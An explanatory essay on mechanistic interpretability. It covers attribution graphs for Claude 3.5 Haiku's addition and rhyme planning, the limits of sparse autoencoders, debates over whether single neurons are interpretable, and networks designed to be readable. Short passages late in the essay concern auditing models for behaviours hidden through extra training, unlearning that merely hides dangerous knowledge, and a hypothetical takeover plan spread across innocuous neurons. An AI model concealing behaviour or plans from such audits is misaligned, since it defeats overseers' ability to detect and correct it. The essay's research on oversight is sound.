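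In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph showed one route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead. The model then answered "Sacramento". A graph describes the replacement model, so without such a test it is only a hypothesis about the original. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced tools that let other researchers produce graphs like this for models whose weights are public.

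### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can run the model on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature is active. When Haiku reads "calc: 36+59=", it works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately:

- Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate features for a sum near 92.
- Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which in turn activates features for a sum ending in 5.

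Later features combine the rough estimate of 92 with the final digit of 5 to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. There is also a route of medium precision.

The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. A feature that detects a sum of 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second. Write p1 and p2 for the amounts when the first number is 1 or 2, and q3 and q4 when the second is 3 or 4. If the feature is active whenever its input is above zero, p1 + q4 and p2 + q3 must both be positive. But:

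(p1 + q4) + (p2 + q3) = (p1 + q3) + (p2 + q4)

At least one of the totals on the right must therefore be positive too, so the feature would wrongly activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can detect the sum in one step from separate information about the two numbers.

The interventions mostly fit this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. Suppressing the rough-size features left the last-digit route mostly intact.

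The best evidence that the "6 + 9" feature performs addition is that the model also uses it in text with no written sum. The feature is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998.

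Researchers can still describe this computation in more than one way. Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10. Around the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs that language models do this with a version of the clock method. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show rougher and finer versions of that method, but some of the features, such as one for answers that start with 9, don't correspond to waves.

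The work on addition also showed how unreliable feature labels can be. The researchers first looked only at texts that activated the "6 + 9" feature, and thought it detected sums ending in 5. They could correct the label because they had a complete table of the feature's responses. Nobody can make such a table for a feature related to refusing a request, and the researchers expect more mistakes in labeling such features.

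### How it plans a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected that Haiku, which writes one token at a time, would improvise most of the line and choose a rhyme only at the last word.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features then affected words in the middle of the line, for example by promoting "like" through features that are active before comparisons.

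The researchers tested this by changing the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". When they instead activated a "green" feature taken from another poem, it wrote lines ending in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, activating "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the chosen word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same change had an effect only at the line break, which suggests that the model chooses its rhyme there. If the features simply made a word more likely wherever they were active, changing them at other tokens would probably have worked too.

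The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may not have had features for the other words, or Haiku may not always plan. The experiment also covers only one line of verse, so it doesn't show how far ahead models plan in longer texts.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. "Satisfying" is their own judgement, so another team might get a different figure. The researchers call their published examples a biased sample because they chose cases that worked, and they estimate that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

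Making a graph readable means leaving things out. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs of different sizes:

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is roughly the share of important inputs that come from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error terms or nodes that the researchers removed. A graph with 27 nodes is much easier for a person to take in than one with 236, but it is about a third less complete. Gross and colleagues faced a similar trade-off between short proofs and strong guarantees.

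The features also don't reproduce the model exactly. The largest transcoder for Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, where 0% would be a perfect copy, and an average of 235 features are active per token. For the 18-layer model, the figures are 11.5% and 88. Researchers call the missing part "dark matter". In one case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a program that would steal passwords. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

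Reconstruction error is hard to judge without knowing how much it harms the model. A common measure compares the rise in the model's loss when the autoencoder's rewritten activations replace the real ones with the rise when zeros replace them. This can make an autoencoder look better than it is, because zeros do so much damage. Suppose the loss is 2 normally, 10 with zeros and 2.25 with the rewritten activations. The autoencoder causes only 3% as much damage as zeros, so it seems to preserve 97% of the layer's contribution. But in the earlier example of a scaling law, the loss rises by the same 0.25 when a model shrinks from a billion weights to 100 million.

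A transcoder could reproduce a model's activations perfectly and still use a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compared two transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". One used separate features for each layer, and its graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthening each other. The other, a cross-layer transcoder, merged the repetition into a few early features, which made its graph much easier to read. But that graph was also less faithful if the original model does go back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features.

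To measure faithfulness more generally, the researchers made the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged much more over further layers. The graphs therefore show fairly well what a change does a few layers later, but poorly what it does many layers later.

The published interventions are also easier tests to pass than they may appear. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, often at unnatural strengths, and choose the layer where the effect is greatest. Some of the effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph, because the method holds earlier layers at the values the graph implies. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes. By that standard, the outputs "Sacramento", 1998 and the lines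 ending in "green" are better evidence than any agreement between the graph and the effects on other features.

### Whether the features belong to the model

Many features are narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became more specific as the dictionary grew. Specific features can also leave gaps in a general one. For example, a feature for American cities can be inactive for New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features.

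The features can also depend on chance. An autoencoder starts with random weights set by a number called the seed, and two autoencoders with different seeds can learn different features from the same activations, so the features can't simply be a list of the model's parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this dependence on the seed among the main problems with sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that are never active.

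Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description. They found similar features in different models, which suggested to them that features aren't just a product of one model. Some features may be stable while others depend on the random seed.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report a more troubling result in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They then used a common test of whether features make sense, in which one language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation of it. A language model then uses the explanation to judge which tokens in other texts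 should activate the feature.

In many settings, the explanations worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave a trained model new random numbers for every token, so the same word was represented differently each time it appeared.

This comparison suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still receives the same numbers whenever "Tuesday" appears in its input, so its activations for that word have something in common. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for "Tuesday", which a language model can easily explain. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for more abstract concepts would.

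A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. But the result is about average scores for large sets of features, and some evidence points the other way. Bricken and colleagues found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and other researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The objection is also weaker against experiments that change what a model writes, such as the rhyme in a couplet, because a random network can't write a couplet at all.

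### Curved representations

Sparse autoencoders treat each feature as a single direction, with a larger activation meaning more of the feature. Some concepts don't fit this description. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in loops. A loop places December next to January, whereas a single direction would have to put them at opposite ends.

In 2026, Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* argued that curved shapes like these are widespread and that autoencoders "shatter" them into pieces. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, gives an example from a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". Perfect rhymes such as "door" are at one end of a surface, near-rhymes such as "car" further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" at the other end. The autoencoder features that make up this surface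 have labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", "Legal opinion party labels" and "Geometry descriptions involving triangle sides". Someone who read only the labels would probably not guess that the features were related to rhyme.

For example, suppose an autoencoder has to describe points on a circle using one feature at a time. With 6 evenly spaced directions, the squared error can be as high as 25%. With 12 it is at most about 7%, and with 24 it is under 2%. More features always give a more accurate reconstruction, but each one covers a smaller part of the circle, and no number of features is the right one. Rotating all the directions by the same angle works equally well, so the random seed could determine which part of the circle each feature covers. Curved shapes could therefore explain some of the narrow and unstable features, though probably not all.

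The shape also matters when researchers try to change a model. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The network's activations for the car's different positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hills, but when they moved the activations in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled or the car jumped. The same would happen with the months on a circle, where the point halfway between January and July is the centre, which isn't any month.

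The car is a simple case, because its position is a single number and the researchers already knew what to look for. Goodfire found the rhyme surface with an automatic method whose details it had not yet published. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that curved and multi-dimensional features limit the view that each feature is a single direction, but that nobody knows how common such features are. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that sparse dictionaries can still find their local structure. Goodfire also considers autoencoders useful for breaking a model into features on a large scale, so the dispute is mostly about whether that is enough.

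### Attention and long answers

Attribution graphs don't explain why a model attends to one token rather than another. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, divide attention into two parts, one that determines which tokens the model attends to and one that determines what it copies from them. The graphs include what the model copies but treat its choice of tokens as given.

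The graph can leave out the most interesting step. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". When Haiku chose 1945 from three options for the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it had copied the letter of the correct option, but not how it had recognised that option as correct.

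Explaining which tokens a model attends to requires considering pairs of features, one from each of two tokens. With about 235 active features per token, each pair of tokens has up to 55,000 pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues consider explaining attention one of the most important problems to solve, and say that their graphs are essentially useless for many prompts where the main computation happens in attention.

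The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter just as much. Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to find out why these features were inactive, but the graph leaves them out. Including every inactive feature would add tens of millions of nodes.

Each graph also describes only one prompt. Researchers can instead examine the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt, but features that overlap have weights between them even if they are never active together. As a result, many of the largest weights have no effect on what the model does. Counting only features that are often active together removes many of these weights, but it also hides cases where one feature always keeps another switched off. For addition, the researchers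 made the weights readable by including only features that are active on sums. They have found most other connections of this kind hard to understand.

Long answers multiply all these difficulties, because each graph explains the choice of a single token. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when the method works, a trained researcher can usually grasp the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take six months to a year of full-time work. The researcher would then have 1,000 separate explanations, each treating the earlier tokens as given, and would still have to work out how an early choice affected the argument hundreds of tokens later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists incompleteness and scalability as open problems, and warns that larger models may develop reasoning that nobody can yet trace.

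## Audits of single neurons

Researchers turned to features partly because two projects in 2023 suggested that single neurons were very hard to interpret. OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL, and judged about 1.7% of them interpretable. At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues had a person score neurons from their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

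Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he argued that most neurons make sense and that researchers can study them without first training a sparse autoencoder. He calls this a working hypothesis and bases it on a new reading of some famous old examples, a retrained image network and an audit of a language model.

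### The cat and car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes an early description of it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Cammarata helped make it famous in a 2020 paper, as an example of a network using one neuron for unrelated things.

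One observer had seen the pictures that activate a particular neuron hundreds of times before he asked what they might have in common. Within seconds he decided it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle has a similar outline. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

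Any two pictures have something in common, so a shared property proves little by itself. The pool table and the train are better evidence, because "V shape" predicts them and "cats or cars" does not. The round shapes also matter, since a strong response to them would have counted against the new description. The cat legs in the old description fit "V shape" less obviously.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape underlies both. The V shape may therefore explain why the neuron responds to both without fully describing when it is active.

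The 2020 paper also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its output over several dog neurons. Cammarata and his co-author Chris Olah thought the network was storing "car" in that combination so that a later layer could recover it. If so, some later neuron should respond to the combination, but Cammarata now says none does. He has found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and a shared pose would be an ordinary explanation for a car detector feeding into a dog neuron. He knows of no other published circuit that shows the same thing.

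### Recursive generalization

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in his newsletter, thezvi, and includes a list of five possible reasons a neuron can look polysemantic. The researcher's tools or the explanations written with them may be bad. The network may have learned badly. The neuron may have branched out from one meaning into related ones, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. Only the fifth reason, superposition, involves a network packing unrelated things into the same neurons because they rarely occur together.

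One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". During training it also came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the pairing of "iy" with "do it yourself" was arbitrary. Cammarata has seen other neurons develop this way. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and saw them start responding to neighbouring concepts.

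The inputs a neuron responds to can be related in ways that are hard to see. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to apparently random strings in web addresses and to some Bengali text. The strings were in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in which "price" becomes "cHJpY2U=". Decoding them gave words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led to "pr".

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too broadly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata would treat a neuron's two or three meanings as a group, since there is presumably a reason the network grouped them.

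Both descriptions can fit the same neuron, and which is better depends on what the description is for. The history from "iy" to "do it yourself" explains why the two share a neuron. But someone who knew only that the neuron began with "iy" could not have predicted what it would later respond to, so a description that predicts its activations has to list the branches. If most neurons have only a few branches, these lists will be short, which would be useful even if Nanda is right about the word "polysemantic".

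### InceptionV1 retrained

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to the researchers who first studied it. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and the network's architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow. Engineers have since improved the design of deep networks for reasons unrelated to interpretability. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with such improvements, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

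Cammarata retrained the network without changing its size or training data. The superposition hypothesis attributes mixed neurons to a shortage of neurons, but the retrained network had to fit as many concepts into the same space as the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that neurons in the smallest networks cover broader concepts. A small network may have one neuron for cars, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If crowding caused the mixing, the smallest networks should have had the most jumbled neurons.

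This is good evidence that the architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1's neurons, though Cammarata himself judged which neurons were easy to interpret. It doesn't show that networks never use superposition, because small networks trained on artificial data do overlap their features. A language model also has to handle a far greater variety of rare things than a network that classifies photographs.

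### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's best-known result comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B and concerns neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The two sides need separate descriptions because of how neurons in recent language models work. Each takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and computes:

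activation = silu(g) × u, where silu(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

When g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u is 2 and about −5.7 if u is −2. When g is −3 and u is 2, the activation is only −0.28, because silu(g) is close to zero. So g acts as a gate, and when g is positive, the activation has the same sign as u. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream. A negative activation therefore adds the opposite of what a positive one adds, and it may occur in quite different texts.

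Many readers compared the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, but Mowshowitz points out that this was not a like-for-like improvement. The audits counted different things:

| Year | Model | What the audit measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Share of neurons whose activations a written explanation predicted well | 1.7% |
| 2023 | Anthropic's one-layer model | Median score from a human rater, out of 14 | 0 |
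| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Share of neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Share of poles with one main job | About 90% |

OpenAI's 2023 project tested written explanations of neurons much as Heap and colleagues later tested explanations of features, but a model predicted how strongly the neuron activated on every token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and the 1.7% are the neurons that scored above 0.7. At a correlation of 0.7, the predictions account for about half of the variation in the real activations.

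A neuron can fail this test and still have a single function. Suppose it is active on one token in a passage of 100, and the explanation names the right topic but leads the model to predict activity on 20 tokens, including the right one. The correlation is then only about 0.2, yet an auditor might well conclude that the neuron has one main meaning.

The new audit of GPT-2 XL used the same model as in 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to about 70% must come from better tools and an easier question. For a random sample of 500, chance could move the 70% by about four percentage points either way, far too little to explain the rise. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the question.

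Cammarata says that the 90% also depends on how weak an activation has to be before an auditor ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of that period, so an auditor who includes weak activations will find more meanings. His tool also attributed some apparently unrelated functions to this neuron. In many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier words. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but he kept one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

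### Removing, predicting and simulating neurons

Almost four weeks after the essay, his group published more formal tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them.

The first test measured how many neurons the model needs at once. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts on each run through the model raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss were 2, for example, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability that the model gives to the right token would typically fall by about 6%. The removed neurons are different each time, so a neuron that makes no difference on one token may be essential on the next. The test shows that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations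 on average, but weak ones could still matter in rare cases that the average hides.

To find out what each neuron does, the researchers then traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

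Research agents, which are language models that run experiments, also wrote descriptions of the neurons. A second model used each description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy. The second model would also do well if the Colorado neuron were described as responding to any American state, since few random passages are about American states. Passages about Utah or Kansas would show whether the description was precise.

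An accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose it is strongly active in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not a passage activates it. In 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick about 5,000 others. The test is good evidence that a description has the right subject, but someone monitoring a model would need to know the error rate on ordinary text.

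The simulation test is harder. The researchers removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones that a model had guessed token by token from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage they considered restorable, which is a smaller share of the total damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this was restorable, the guesses would undo about 0.006. Each test covers only one neuron, so the result doesn't measure how well the model would perform with guessed activations for all its neurons. Small errors in each could add up, as they did in the proofs of Gross and colleagues.

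The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. They could hardly have done this if the neuron descriptions fit only the examples they were based on. But other texts might still activate the same neuron for a different reason.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a critique of both Goodfire publications, goes back to why researchers wanted to understand neurons in the first place. They hoped to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tried. The critique therefore turns on which texts the researchers use. A description can match a neuron on billions of tokens of ordinary text and still be wrong about the unusual prompt on which the model misbehaves. Searching for texts that activate a neuron in ways its description doesn't predict would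 test this more directly.

### How many neurons a token needs

A pseudonymous group repeated the removal test on more models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed in order to stay within it. As models grew, they needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

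| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to examine the 286,000 neurons for a single token.

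The group also found that the 92.2% figure depends on which neurons are counted. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has a shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token, and they left it untouched. In each layer they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token, or 7.8%. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that they kept about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons had been ranked together, 12% would have been enough. Both shares are still small, so the correction weakens the claim but does not overturn it.

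In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert processes only the tokens that the model sends to it. The group also found that, in two such models, this sorting accounted for much of the neurons' apparent tendency to respond to only a few kinds of token. When the group sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

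These results bear on a disagreement about whether larger models are easier to understand. Cammarata thinks they are, because their neurons respond to narrower concepts and are easier to recognise. He describes one that tracks the feeling of being proved right when a bargain works better than an expensive alternative. He also expects explanations to constrain each other, like answers in a crossword, so that the task gets easier as people explain more of the model. The counts don't contradict him on either point, but they show that an explanation of one token has more parts in a larger model. The whole explanation could still be easier to understand if each part takes less effort, but nobody has measured that effort.

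### What a neuron adds

The studies so far mostly start from the texts that activate a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, using a method called the J-lens to put it into words. Neither works for Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in readable networks.

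One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about password cracking and for one about the Bible. Its output is the same in both cases, although it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron. It makes the model more likely to write "John", which is right for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

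Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a percentage of cases, whereas Cammarata's 90% is a percentage of neurons. A neuron could mean one thing in half of all texts and something unrelated in the other half without ever adding both at once. Still, the result suggests that when a neuron is active, a researcher can usually say what it is contributing in that case.

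The researchers also studied facts, which seem to be spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could interpret them individually even though no single neuron stored the whole fact. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved them to other layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons across a model.

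A companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests neurons as tools. Neurons chosen for the purpose generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the outputs of chosen neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model through extra training. The most worrying result was that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to delete dangerous knowledge, appeared to hide it and leave it in the model. These uses don't require a description of every neuron, so they can succeed even if nobody ever produces a complete account of a model.

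### Naming neurons and explaining what they do together

A complete list of neuron descriptions would not completely explain a network, because it would leave out how later parts of the network combine the neurons' outputs. For example, the descriptions of the XOR network's two neurons are also true of the version that computes AND, which differs only in its output multipliers.

Nanda makes this objection in Hindustan Times with a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The labels would be accurate but would not reveal the plan. He thinks people may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. He called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

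Cammarata agrees that people have to study circuits as well as neurons. He doubts that researchers can simply look for a "deception" neuron, because he expects deceptive behaviour to consist of many smaller parts that they will have to discover. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, but he calls the most optimistic version of this idea highly speculative.

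There is some evidence that people can explain groups of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons divide a model's computation into as few active parts as sparse autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. A large model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons for one token, presumably because most of the others deal with what the sentence is about. But grammar is easy to check, since the researchers knew beforehand what the right answer was and what would count as a change. Researchers looking for a plan that nobody has described would know neither.

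Even a small unexplained share is large in absolute terms. Qwen's published configuration file gives Qwen3-32B 25,600 neurons in each of its 64 layers, for a total of 1,638,400 neurons, or 3,276,800 poles. If Cammarata's estimate holds for the whole model, between 66,000 and 131,000 poles (2% to 4%) are not understood, and about 229,000 more have two functions. No single token uses all of the neurons. In inneratom-ai's study, the largest Qwen3 model needs 187,000 neurons for one token. If 2% to 4% of those were also not understood, every token would depend on about 3,700 to 7,500 such neurons.

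Some of those neurons may do nothing important, but counting the poles with one main job doesn't limit how much harm the other poles could do together, so the count can't support a guarantee. Labels alone would also fail ARC's test for the small networks in AlgZoo, because they don't provide an estimate of a network's accuracy.

At 20 words for each pole, the descriptions would total about 65 million words. A person working full-time could read them in a little over two years, compared with 1,000 years for the weights. But each neuron in Qwen3-32B has 15,360 weights, so a sentence or two about it leaves out most of what determines how strongly one neuron affects another.

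People therefore disagree about the wider importance of the work. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, responded with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. thezvi interprets this response as Yudkowsky slightly lowering his estimate of the danger. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure. The study would at least show whether auditors outside Goodfire reach the same verdict on the same kind of neuron.

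Such a study would still cover only the neurons. Their weights make up about three-quarters of Qwen3-32B, and most of the rest belong to attention, which has no neurons to label. An audit could therefore find a clear function for every pole in the model without explaining why the model attended to one token rather than another.

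## Networks designed to be readable

Auditors have to work with a network as it was trained, but builders could choose a design that makes the trained network easier to read. Builders don't learn how a network works just by building it, but people can still demand that they use only designs they will be able to understand. Design makes some difference, since Cammarata's changes to the architecture of InceptionV1 made nearly every neuron in its last layer easy to interpret. It then matters how much accuracy a readable network loses or how much extra computing power it needs, and how much of it people can really read.

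### Rules in place of black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that models used for decisions about matters such as parole, medical treatment and loans should be readable by design. She objects to the common practice of adding a second, simpler model to explain a complicated one. If the second model always agreed with the first, nobody would need the first. If it agrees 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and users can't tell which. Even a model that agrees perfectly may use different factors. For example, a rule that predicts arrests from race could closely match a model that uses only age and criminal record, because those are correlated with race, but the rule would misdescribe how the model works.

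Her best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. It takes in more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, the following rules predicted arrests within two years about as accurately:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
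3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A computer found these rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, it adds a rule only if that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain an error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

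COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is secret, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about neural networks. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but one team submitted a readable model that was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize.

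Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. When data is limited, many different models are often about equally accurate. The larger this set of models, the more likely it is to include a readable one. She presents this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular task.

Critics usually reply that none of this works for language. Rudin's claim about accuracy mostly concerns data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. A single token means little without the text around it, and nobody has written a list of rules that can hold a conversation the way a large language model does. Rudin accepts that images raise a similar problem, because a short rule about individual pixels would make no sense. To address this, her group built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of their training pictures. Such a network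 might classify a bird as a sparrow because the bird's head and throat look like those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. People can see which parts the network matched, but training still determines what counts as similar.

### Setting most weights to zero

For language, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, kept the transformer design but removed most of its connections. They trained small models on Python code, and after each training step they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They lowered the share of weights they kept over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron that could have read all 2,048 numbers in the residual stream then read only a handful. Spreading a concept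 over many places uses up connections, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

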